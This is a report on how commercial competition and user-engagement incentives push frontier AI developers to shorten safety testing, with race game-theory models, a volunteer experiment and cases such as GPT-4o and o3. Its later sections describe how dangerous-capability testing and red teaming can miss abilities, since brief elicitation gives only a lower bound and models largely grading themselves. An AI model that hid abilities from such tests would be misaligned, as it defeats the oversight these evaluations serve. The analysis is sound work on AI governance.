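# How competition and user engagement pull AI companies away from governance requirements, and which risk management and audit tools hold up

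## What AI companies are asked to do and what they are paid to do

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude). Their models write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision, and the same abilities can help someone write malware or plan a biological attack. Governments therefore expect these companies to test their models, limit the dangers they find and hold a model back when its safeguards fall short, and the companies have promised much of this themselves. In this report, a "governance requirement" is anything a developer should do to limit harm, whether the duty comes from a law, a regulator or the company's own published promise.

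Meeting these requirements takes staff, computing power and time. It rarely brings in money, at least not directly.

### How a frontier developer earns money

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists four sources of income: advertising, consumer subscriptions, products for businesses, and usage-priced APIs, which let customers' own software send requests to the model. More use tends to bring in more money from all four. Customers who pay by usage owe more with every request. Most advertising campaigns on ChatGPT either pay by the click or bid for an outcome such as a purchase, and both need conversations for the ads to appear in. Heavy users on a flat subscription cost the company more in computing without paying more, but subscribers who hardly open the app are more likely to cancel.

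Advertising is still a small part of OpenAI's revenue. It reached a pace of $1 billion a year by the end of August 2026, less than 200 days after launch. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that put the company's total revenue at about $50 billion a year in November. The August advertising figure is around 2% of that, though advertising revenue has presumably grown since. The $50 billion is "annualized" revenue, which OpenAI calculates by adding income from active subscriptions to a projection of a year's usage based on recent data. A busy month therefore raises the figure investors see well before OpenAI has received a year's worth of the money.

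Early release pays because customers move their spending to whichever model is currently best. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026). Its growth then slowed to 45% over the third quarter, which *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes mainly to a period when its models had lost ground to rivals' in practical use. OpenAI grew by 50% between the second and third quarters, then stalled for two months and ended November 20% below what it had hoped for. Insiders blamed the poor debut of its newest model, GPT-6.2, a connection also reported in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Factors other than model quality may have contributed in both cases, and Mowshowitz mentions claims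 that Anthropic's slowdown was partly seasonal. Still, gaining or losing a lead in model quality seems to affect revenue within a few months, and a company earns nothing from customers on a better model while it is still being tested.

Investors' expectations give AI companies more reason to release products quickly and increase their use. OpenAI made an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest reported quarter, so it depends on outside money, and Landymore describes investors as hesitant to provide more. Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public in November 2026. Months earlier, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had credited the company's lead largely to its early focus on business customers and warned that the lead could be fleeting. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards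 could slow product releases or limit what the company earns from its most capable models. This is a reasonable concern for shareholders, but it means they can see an effective safeguard as a cost.

Anthropic's legal form is supposed to soften this conflict. Its share-sale filing, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), says that as a public benefit corporation it must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty gives directors room to accept lower profits for the sake of safety, but it doesn't specify how much lower.

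### The four steps of risk management, and two kinds of audit

Risk management is an organisation's routine for finding out what could go wrong and doing something about it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis that more than 100 experts helped to produce, describes four connected parts: identifying risks, analysing them, mitigating them, and governing the whole process.

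Suppose a restaurant chain has a branch on the ground floor of an apartment building. In the identification step, the manager walks through the kitchen asking what could go wrong and notices that grease collects in the duct above the fryer and could catch fire. Analysis means estimating how likely a fire is and how bad it would be, then comparing the result with the risk the chain is willing to run. To treat the risk, the manager can have the duct cleaned every month, install an extinguishing system or take fried food off the menu. Governance settles who is responsible for this work, including who keeps the cleaning log, who hears about a near miss and who may shut the kitchen even when the restaurant is full. It is listed last but applies to the other three steps, which the chain has to repeat whenever the kitchen changes.

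At a frontier developer, identification includes threat modelling, which means mapping how someone could misuse a model or how it could malfunction. For the analysis, staff test the model for dangerous abilities and bring in "red teams", people who try to break its safeguards as an attacker would. Treatment can mean filtering the model's output, restricting access or postponing the release. Governance covers incident reports, whistleblower protection and a clear assignment of responsibility.

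The comparison fails at the second step because AI developers have little data comparable to the long records of kitchen fires that fire engineers work from, and tests before release often fail to predict how a model behaves in real use. Bengio and colleagues note that developers' published safety policies typically lack explicit numerical limits on risk, unlike the approaches common in aviation and nuclear power. They also found no established way to validate, before release, a developer's decision that the remaining risk is acceptable. In most cases, then, the company that stands to earn from the release also decides how much risk everyone else should bear.

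An audit is a formal check on such work. It can examine the model itself or the company's compliance with its own rules and those set by others. In an internal audit, the auditor works for the organisation but reports to someone above the people under review. The restaurant chain might employ an inspector who visits the branches and reports to the board of directors, so that no branch manager can suppress the findings. The inspector can visit on any day and read any log, but is paid by the chain. An external audit is done by an outsider, such as the fire department or a specialist firm. The outsider has less to lose by writing a harsh report, but sees only what the chain must show or chooses to show. A firm that the chain picks and pays also has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

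### Where the requirements come from

The first detailed requirements for frontier models came from their developers. In 2023, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the idea of a safety framework, a public document setting out how a developer will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its models. Anthropic published the first in September of that year. Most frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that are supposed to trigger stronger safeguards. For example, if tests show that a model could give a novice real help with a biological weapon, the developer must tighten security before going further.

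In May 2024, at a summit of governments and companies in Seoul, sixteen developers signed a voluntary commitment to publish safety frameworks. Four more had joined by December 2025, when METR, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), counted twelve published frameworks. Nine of the twelve set conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight set conditions for halting its development.

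The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, imposes transparency, copyright and safety duties on providers of general-purpose models. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks, so a company that breaks a commitment in its framework can now be breaking the law. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, requires developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents.

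### Harm that falls on other people

Economists use the word "externality" for a harm that falls on people other than those who profit from causing it. The restaurant example shows why this leads to too little prevention. Suppose that monthly duct cleaning costs $15,000 a year and reduces the expected damage from fire by $40,000 a year, of which $10,000 is damage to the restaurant and $30,000 is damage to the apartments upstairs. The cleaning saves everyone together $25,000 a year more than it costs. But the owner pays the full $15,000 and saves only $10,000, so an owner who looks only at the restaurant's accounts will see a $5,000 loss and skip the cleaning.

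The same reasoning applies to any amount of spending. Let *s* be what a company spends on prevention and *H(s)* the total expected harm, which falls as *s* rises, but by less with each extra dollar. Let *a* be the share of the harm that the company itself pays for. The company's total cost, *s + aH(s)*, is lowest when one more dollar of prevention would avert 1/*a* dollars of harm. For society, spending should continue until one more dollar averts just one dollar of harm. A company that bears a quarter of the harm will therefore stop when another dollar would still prevent four dollars of harm. This result doesn't depend on competition, so a monopolist would stop at the same point.

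The size of *a* for a frontier developer is hard to estimate. Bengio and colleagues argue that companies have less reason to invest in safety where harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace, and many AI harms are all three. They give the example of someone using an AI system to make sexual images of a person without consent. The victim suffers psychological and social harm that the cost of developing the product doesn't include. A court could in principle make the company pay for that harm. But responsibility may be spread across the model's developer, the firm that built an application on it and the person who typed the request, and Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain whether existing liability law is adequate for such cases.

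Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more damage than the whole insurance industry has the capacity to cover. A company can't pay more than its assets and insurance cover, so victims would bear the remaining losses unless a government stepped in.

Developers still bear some of the cost of an unsafe product, because it can bring lawsuits and drive customers away. The Morningstar analyst calls safety central to Anthropic's brand. The theory predicts that a developer will spend less on prevention than it should, but it may still spend a great deal.

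### Competition and engagement

Two further pressures add to this basic shortfall. One is competition, which rewards speed. If a second restaurant opens across the street, closing for a day to clean the duct costs the first restaurant business as well as the cleaner's fee, because some of the diners who go to the rival that day will keep going there. Bengio and colleagues describe the same trade-off among AI developers, where a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious one. They add that governments may hesitate to slow their own developers if they believe other countries will not do the same. Anthropic's position fits this pattern. On Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, the company will admit outside evaluators on its own initiative but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too.

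Developers have nonetheless adopted some safety measures that no law required, and whether these survive competition is partly an empirical question. Bengio and colleagues concede that the evidence is thin. Most frameworks are recent, companies have published little about how they apply them, and as of February 2026 no standardised external audits checked compliance. One study they cite found that companies had kept some earlier voluntary commitments and neglected others. Bengio and colleagues also judged it too early to assess in detail how the new legal requirements will affect companies' practices or the risks themselves. The market-failure argument therefore gives good reason to expect trouble, but it does not measure how much competition has reduced caution.

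Companies that compete on engagement benefit from holding people's attention. Engagement metrics measure how much people use a product, such as how many open it each day or week, how often they come back, and how long they stay. One example is OpenAI's figure of more than 1 billion weekly ChatGPT users. These metrics are easy to collect and available quickly, and they partly reflect whether a product is useful, since people tend to return to a tool that helps them. But they count a person who comes back every evening for good answers the same as one who comes back because the chatbot flatters them and they have stopped calling their friends.

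OpenAI says that it keeps advertisements separate from ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers have no influence on what the model writes. If so, that removes one way for commercial interests to distort the product. But OpenAI still has a financial incentive to encourage frequent use, because more and longer conversations leave more room for ads, and subscribers renew what they use.

Competition and the pursuit of user engagement often occur together, since rivals compete for attention as well as technical leadership, but they call for different remedies. Competition mostly affects when a company releases a model and how much it tests the model first, while the pursuit of engagement affects how the company trains and designs the product, and continues for as long as people use it. If a rule made every developer wait three months before a release, a developer would lose much less ground to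 rivals by waiting. The rule would not change a company's incentive to prolong conversations with a chatbot that earns more the longer people talk to it, and a developer with no rivals would still have that incentive.

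## Why a developer that values safety may still release too early

A company that pays for only part of the harm it causes will spend too little on prevention even if it has no rivals. Rivals create a further problem, even for companies whose managers sincerely want to avoid harm. OpenAI wrote in 2019 that each company might prefer to compete with safe systems, but many believe they can't because another company might beat them to market. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when that belief is correct.

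### Two firms sharing a market

Suppose two firms are about to release similar models into a market worth 100. Each must decide, without knowing the other's decision, whether to test for one month or three. If they release together, they split the market equally; otherwise, the first to release gets 80 and the other gets 20. A model has a 10% chance of causing an accident after one month of testing and a 2% chance after three. An accident costs the firm responsible 30 and outsiders 200.

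The firm's own expected accident cost is therefore 3 after short testing and 0.6 after long testing. Subtracting this from its revenue gives its expected earnings:

| | Rival tests for one month | Rival tests for three months |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm tests for one month** | 47 | 77 |
| **Firm tests for three months** | 19.4 | 49.4 |

If the rival tests for three months, the firm earns 77 by rushing and 49.4 by waiting. If the rival tests for one month, the firm earns 47 by rushing and 19.4 by waiting. Rushing is the better choice either way, so both firms rush and earn 47 each, although both would have earned 49.4 by waiting. This is a prisoner's dilemma. People outside the two firms lose far more from it, since their expected losses rise from 8 to 40. A single firm that owned the whole market would test for three months, because the only disadvantage of waiting in this example is that a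 rival can release first.

Making accidents more expensive for the firm would lead it to test longer only if the cost were very high. Longer testing reduces the chance of an accident by 8 percentage points but costs the firm 30 in sales, whatever the rival does. If *L* is the firm's own cost from an accident, waiting pays only when 0.08 × *L* is more than 30, so *L* must exceed 375. Under full liability, the firm would pay for all the harm it caused, 230 in total, and would still test for only one month. A firm that pays nothing to outsiders, but whose managers care about outsiders' losses exactly as much as the firm's own, would also release after one month.

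Full liability usually gives a firm the right incentive because the firm bears every cost of its decision. Here it doesn't, because the extra 30 that the firm earns by being first comes out of its rival's sales and adds nothing for society as a whole. Rushing raises the expected cost of accidents, counting everyone's losses, by only 18.4, so the firm still has an incentive to rush even if it is liable for all of them.

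If the first firm's advantage is smaller, with 60 for the early firm and 40 for the late one, waiting costs only 10 in sales and the threshold for *L* falls to 125. Full liability is then enough to make a firm wait, although a firm that pays only its own 30 would still rush. The threshold is higher when testing does less to reduce accidents. If two more months of tests lowered the accident risk by only 2 points, the threshold in the 80/20 market would rise to 1,500.

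### What formal models of the race add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first extremely powerful AI, in which the number of competing teams can vary. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works safely with a probability equal to the chosen safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing, from 0 if it doesn't care who wins to 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

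When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of *n* teams settles on a safety level of *μ*/(*en*) or 1, whichever is lower. More teams mean less safety because a team's shortcuts matter to it only if it wins, and with more teams it wins less often. If *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, two teams will take full precautions, so there is no risk of disaster. With five teams, each chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the risk is 60%.

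Information about capability also makes the race more dangerous. With the same values and two teams, the risk rises from zero to 33% if each team learns its own capability, and to 42% if each also learns the other's. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front. There are exceptions. When enmity is low and capability matters little, teams can be safer knowing everyone's capability than knowing only their own. And when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, adding teams lowers the risk, because a weak and therefore reckless team is less likely to win.

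Later work narrows the finding about information. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models states competing for a dangerous military technology. In the model, states compete less when they learn they are far apart, but have more reason to cut corners when they learn they are close. In a summary of the work, Emery-Xu and colleagues add that public knowledge can also keep a state from wrongly believing it is behind and racing as a result.

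*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory to study how the length of the race affects safety. It models a population of players who tend to copy whoever is doing better. Each player needs a number of steps to reach a large prize and earns a small payment at every step. Safe players pay for precautions. Unsafe players skip them and move *s* times as fast, but run a risk *p* of a setback that wipes out their gains. A third group starts safe and then copies the rival's last move.

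In a short race, the prize outweighs everything else. Two unsafe players reach it *s* times sooner than two safe players, but lose it with probability *p*. Both would do better being safe when *p* > 1 − 1/*s*. But safe play spreads through the population only at a higher risk, when *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*), because an unsafe player who meets a safe one takes the whole prize.

If unsafe players move 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds for setback risk are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, players become safe without being forced. Between 33% and 78%, all players would gain from safety but end up unsafe, as in the two-firm example. Below 33%, they are unsafe and earn more that way, so Han and colleagues conclude that regulation there would do harm. Long races have different results because payments along the way matter more than the prize. At a setback risk of 60%, unsafe players came to dominate short races,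 while safe and conditional players came to dominate long ones.

Han and colleagues' advice against regulating low-risk races should be applied with care, because they measure welfare by the players' average payoff, which leaves out harm to people outside the race. A technology with a 20% chance of ruining its developer would fall in the range where they favour speed, however many bystanders it might injure.

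*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) analyzes the choice of a release date, which is closer to what companies decide. Two firms each develop a model whose quality improves quickly at first and then more slowly. A better model sells for more and does less harm. The first firm to release gets a market share *α* of more than half, and both firms prefer money now to money later.

In Qi's example with *α* = 0.7 and arbitrary units of time, a monopolist would release at 2.40 and a planner who counted the harm to society would wait until 2.64, but competition brings the release forward to 0.38. By Qi's formulas, the model has then reached about 32% of its maximum quality, compared with 93% at the planner's date. Nearly all of the gap between the competitive and planner's dates comes from fear of the rival rather than from ignoring the harm. A tax equal to the harm delays the release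 only to 0.78, for the same reason that full liability fails in the two-firm example. A larger first-mover share or more firms makes the first release even earlier.

Qi calls the paper preliminary, and its prediction that both firms will release at time 0.38 doesn't follow from its own payoffs. If one firm releases then, the other would earn about 0.21 by waiting until 2.40, compared with 0.15 by releasing at the same time, so it should wait. The paper's finding that the first release comes early still holds.

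*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides a limited budget between speed and safety. When the same total budget is split among more firms, they spend more of it on speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that drops out would still suffer from a rival's catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

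In most of these models, adding rivals reduces safety. But they are all built on the assumptions that safety work slows a firm down and that the first firm to finish earns much more than the rest. Both assumptions are open to question in the AI industry, so the models' similar results are weak evidence about it.

### An experiment with paid volunteers

Evidence about how people behave in such a race is scarce. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had online volunteers play a version of the evolutionary model's game. Participants played in pairs, each as a company in a technology race. In every round, a player chose either Safe, which advanced them one step, or Unsafe, which advanced them one and a half steps and paid more in that round. From the fifth round onwards, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each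 round.

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. The player who was ahead at the end of the game won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose all their earnings from the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

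Participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Before collecting data, the researchers had publicly registered a prediction that people would be safer at 90% than at 60%, but they weren't. The researchers had also expected willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, to predict unsafe choices, but it didn't. They added the 10% group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group, so the groups differed in more than the risk they faced.

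The rules made a little unsafe play profitable, even at a maximum risk of 90%. Two players who chose Safe in all nine rounds would earn 59 units each. If one of them chose Unsafe just once, that player would win the whole prize with a 10% risk of a setback, for an expected 99 units.

When the data didn't support their main predictions, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had. In one analysis, an unsafe last move by the rival raised the log-odds of an unsafe choice by 0.86, enough to turn a 50% chance into about 70%. The size of this effect is uncertain. Among players who had just chosen Safe themselves, the estimate was 0.64 in the fuller version of that analysis, but 0.28 and narrowly short of statistical significance in another that allowed each pair its own general level of unsafe play. Some of the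 apparent response to the rival may reflect pairs in which both players were inclined to take risks.

The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the log-odds of choosing Unsafe by 0.30 in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and by 0.24 in another (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a safe rival, the estimate had the opposite sign, with those further ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again. Theory doesn't predict a simple effect either. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) modelled states and found that a laggard that is weak, or whose rival is only moderately hostile, doesn't deploy a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

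The experiment is limited as evidence about companies. Every player had a rival, so it can't show how much less risk people would take without one. A setback hurt only the player who caused it. The players were also individuals competing for £2 over a few minutes, with no board, lawyers or regulator to answer to. The results are consistent with one competitor's shortcuts encouraging another's, but they don't measure how strong that effect is among frontier developers.

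### How competition can reward caution

Companies compete in many industries without abandoning safety. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three were at OpenAI, explains why. Customers who can recognise an unsafe product will pay less for it or refuse to buy it. Accidents damage a company's reputation, lead to lawsuits and may bring burdensome regulation on the whole industry. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years has reason to avoid these consequences.

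Drug companies have a great deal to gain from reaching the market early, yet they don't race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and customers together have made safety failures expensive. A company that can't sell a drug until a regulator has accepted its trials gains nothing by skipping them, but it can still compete to run good trials quickly.

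The advantage of being first may also be smaller than in the race models. A later company can learn from the leader's research, see what customers want and wait until the rules are clearer. Askell and colleagues cite research suggesting that these advantages often outweigh those of going first. They say their own account of AI competition covers the more pessimistic scenarios, in which the first mover has at least a moderate advantage.

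Customers influence a firm's choice much more if they react before an accident than if they react after one. In the two-firm example, even if all of a firm's customers would abandon its product after an accident, a firm that rushes against a careful rival can still expect to earn 69, compared with 48.4 if it waits, because it will probably have no accident. But if many customers refuse to buy until they have seen evidence of thorough testing, the early firm's market share shrinks. Once it falls below 52.4, both firms will test for three months, even if neither owes outsiders anything.

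AI customers are often badly placed to push developers toward safety. Askell and colleagues point out that buyers can't judge the safety of a complex model, and that even its developer may find safety hard to measure. Customers also care mainly about harm to themselves. A business will soon drop a model that deletes its files, but it loses nothing by using one that does its accounts well but would help a stranger make a biological weapon. Competition for business customers can therefore make models more reliable without reducing the gravest risks to other people.

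*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) describes a case in which a developer's own interests favour caution about a wider danger. A new model can help people both defend and attack computer systems. Releasing it to everyone at once tends to help attackers more, because they need only a working attack, while defenders have to build and test a repair. In the paper's simulations, giving defenders early access was the developer's own best choice in 80–95% of cases. However, those simulations relied on estimates from language models. They also included no competitors, so a company with a rival about to release might decide differently.

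Another objection is that race models misjudge the value of winning. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that supporters of racing overestimate what the winner gains, and that racing increases the risks and makes opponents more likely to race. If so, restraint can be in a competitor's own interest. This argument is more convincing for a race that could end in catastrophe for everyone, including the winner, than for an ordinary product release, where the firm that releases early keeps the extra customers it gains.

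A firm that slows down might also slow its rivals. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, competitors respond to a credible promise of caution by becoming more cautious too, which can leave every firm better off. This does not happen in the two-firm example, because a firm that knew its rival would wait could take 80% of the market. A public promise may therefore restrain competitors or give them an opening, depending on how much they could gain by ignoring it.

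### What decides between the two

Experts consider competition a serious danger that countermeasures can reduce. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Competitive dynamics was among the five risks rated most severe. On average, the experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, if companies and governments carried on as usual. When the experts assumed practical countermeasures, they still put five risks above 10%, but competitive dynamics was not one of them. These figures are opinions, and nobody can yet check them against a record of such events.

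Askell and colleagues list five things that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety, and four of them correspond to numbers in the two-firm table. Companies cooperate more readily when both do well by being careful (49.4), when a careful firm loses little to a careless rival (19.4), when a careless firm gains little from a careful rival (77), and when both do badly by being careless (47). The fifth is trust that the other company will be careful. Trust alone wouldn't help in the example, because a firm certain that its rival would wait would still do better by rushing. Trust starts to matter once the numbers have changed enough to make waiting the best reply to a careful rival.

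For frontier developers, the most important unknown is how long an early lead lasts. Delay is expensive when customers move quickly to a better model, but those customers can also move back. Suppose a model earns money for twelve months and the early firm has its 80% share only for the two months before its rival releases a model. The market then splits 55/45 over the year, and the accident cost at which a firm will wait falls from 375 to 62.5. A firm that had to pay for a sixth of the harm to outsiders would wait. Anything that ties customers to their first supplier, such as software built around one company's model, raises that threshold again.

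Frontier developers release models repeatedly, so they can respond to each other's behaviour. Suppose that both firms in the original example test each model for three months until one releases early, after which both test for only one month. The firm that releases early gains an extra 27.6 once but loses 2.4 on every later release. Cooperation lasts only if each firm values its next release at least 92% as much as its current one. Full liability lowers that figure to 39%, because each firm would then lose 18.4 per release if both switched to one month of testing. Liability that is too weak to prevent a single early release can still help rivals keep testing for longer.

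This reasoning fails if a developer believes that the next model will settle the race permanently, because it then expects no later releases in which a rival could retaliate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that well-designed liability could still deter an unsafe launch in such a race, because the leader can't reliably rule out disaster. But the threat of liability has to outweigh a very large prize, and a company's limited ability to pay weakens that threat.

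Repeated cooperation also requires each firm to know what the other has done. Armstrong and colleagues warn that information can make a race worse, while Askell and colleagues recommend openness, but they are discussing different kinds of information. A developer has a reason to hurry if it learns that a rival's model is nearly as good as its own, but a reason to keep testing if it learns that the rival is still testing. Release dates and benchmark scores are public, but rivals usually learn how long and how thoroughly a developer tested a model only if the developer publishes this.

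## How release dates squeeze safety testing

Much of a model's safety testing can't start until the model is nearly finished. If training runs late and the launch date doesn't move, testers have less time. The race models reduce early release to a choice between waiting and rushing. For safety staff, rushing means a shorter schedule, and that affects which version they test and which tests they attempt.

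### What testers need before a launch

Developers save snapshots of a model during training, called checkpoints, and often give testers an early one so that testing can begin sooner. Later training can add abilities or change how the model responds to dangerous requests, so results from an early checkpoint may not hold for the released model. Waiting for the final version avoids this problem but leaves less time to test before release.

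*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides what outside testers need into access to the model, information about it, and time. At the lowest level of access, testers can only send requests and read the answers. A model may be able to do what it refuses to do, so testers also want a version without safeguards. With deeper access, they can examine the model's internal calculations or train it further to see what an attacker could get out of it. Information about the developer's own tests helps them find what the developer missed.

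Testers also need skill and computing power. A model may fail a hacking task because it lacks the ability, or because testers didn't give it the right instructions and tools. Testers therefore reword the task, give the model more attempts and write "scaffolds", software that lets it run commands and correct its mistakes. This work is called elicitation. According to Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR had only a short time with OpenAI's o3 in 2025, used simple scaffolds and expected that more effort would have produced higher scores.

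With enough time, testers can design tests for a specific model, repair faulty ones and repeat those with unclear results. In a few days, they can mostly run existing tests, which may not cover a new model's new abilities. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, faced this problem with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. It received a first checkpoint 12 days before the launch and a second one two days later. Apollo expected the necessary experiments to take a long time to develop, so it declined to give a formal assessment, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which draws on Anthropic's published documents.

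### A launch date set before the tests

OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in May 2024 shows how a launch date can take priority over safety testing. It was the company's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework for safety. According to a Washington Post article carried by the Sun Journal, OpenAI's leaders set a May launch date, and the company invited employees to a launch party before the framework's tests had begun.

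The team responsible for those tests saw in April that time would be tight. It agreed with company leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. Staff rehearsed so that they could start as soon as the model arrived, and they spent hundreds of thousands of dollars preparing human evaluators in different cities. They also warned the internal group that reviews test results that it would have little time. The tests took one week.

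One person familiar with the matter told the Post, "We basically failed at the process." A member of the testing team said the week was long enough but "squeezed", and that OpenAI was rethinking its approach. A spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners.

The fallback plan was a sensible precaution because it let the team keep an alarming model from the public without persuading anyone to postpone the launch. But it also meant that the test results would determine which version OpenAI launched in May, not whether it launched one.

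GPT-4o also received testing beyond that week. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes more than 100 outside red teamers who worked on successive versions from early March to late June. The model launched on May 13, before that work ended, though OpenAI held back some audio and video features in the meantime. OpenAI found no more than a borderline medium risk in any of the framework's categories, and employees had expected the model to pass. The episode is good evidence that the launch date took priority over the testing schedule, but not that the tests missed something dangerous.

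Outsiders couldn't judge this at launch because OpenAI didn't publish GPT-4o's system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, until August 8, 87 days later. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised to "continue" publishing its findings with each frontier release and listed GPT-4o among its examples. When a system card is late, customers can't use it to decide whether to adopt the model, and outside experts can't object to a weak test until people are already using the product. A late card doesn't prove that the testing was late or poor.

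### From six months to a few days

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing from months to days. Eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested models for it described the change, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, and found some worrying capabilities only after two months. For o3, some had less than a week. One person testing o3 called the shift "reckless".

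The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports a former employee's criticism that OpenAI tested checkpoints instead of the models it released. OpenAI replied that the two were nearly identical. OpenAI had also promised to test specially trained versions of its models for dangerous uses such as making biological weapons, but the Financial Times found that it had done this only with older, less capable models.

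OpenAI (2025) stated in o3's system card that METR's work took 15 days, while METR put it at three weeks. Both periods are much shorter than six months but longer than "days" suggests. METR evaluated earlier checkpoints, although OpenAI wrote that it also gave outside assessors the final candidates.

Miclchen collected other published figures with an AI model's help and spot-checked them. The selection below includes results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, and SecureBio, which tests for biological risks.

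| Model | Launch | Outside tester | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | about a week |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | three weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
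| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Short testing windows are common in the table. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Only GPT-5 comes close, since METR received its first checkpoint four weeks before the launch. The figures don't show a steady decline in testing time. METR had longer with GPT-5 than with o1-preview a year earlier, while the UK institute's time with Anthropic's models fell by more than half in under three months. Many models are missing because nobody published a figure for them.

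By July 2026, some testers were again reporting that they had days where they used to have weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Several often had to share one connection to a model with a usage cap, so large tests couldn't be finished in the days available. Good tests were also becoming more expensive. A client had asked the testing company EquiStamp for a harder cybersecurity test built on unpublished software flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and EquiStamp's chief executive said he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

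### Is faster testing worse testing?

In its main response to the Financial Times, OpenAI said that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". OpenAI argued more fully in a framework update a few days later that it could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and therefore needed automated tests that could keep up. Experts would still carry out slower "deep dives" to check that those tests measured the right things.

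Computing power can replace calendar time in some kinds of testing. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) reports more than 700,000 processor-hours of automated attacks on the safeguards of its new models. That work would take about 29 days on 1,000 processors, or three days on 10,000. Human testers couldn't try nearly as many attacks even in months.

Automation helps less when each step depends on the one before. A tester who notices an odd answer has to work out what caused it, write a new test and interpret that result too. AI models can do some of this work, but then someone has to check them. Mowshowitz complains in *Claude Opus 4.6* that most of that model's system card consists of Claude evaluating Claude with little human supervision. ailabwatch points out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI's framework treats any single attempt to bring out a model's abilities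 as a lower bound on what it can do. If so, a model that passes a quick test may still have the dangerous ability it was tested for.

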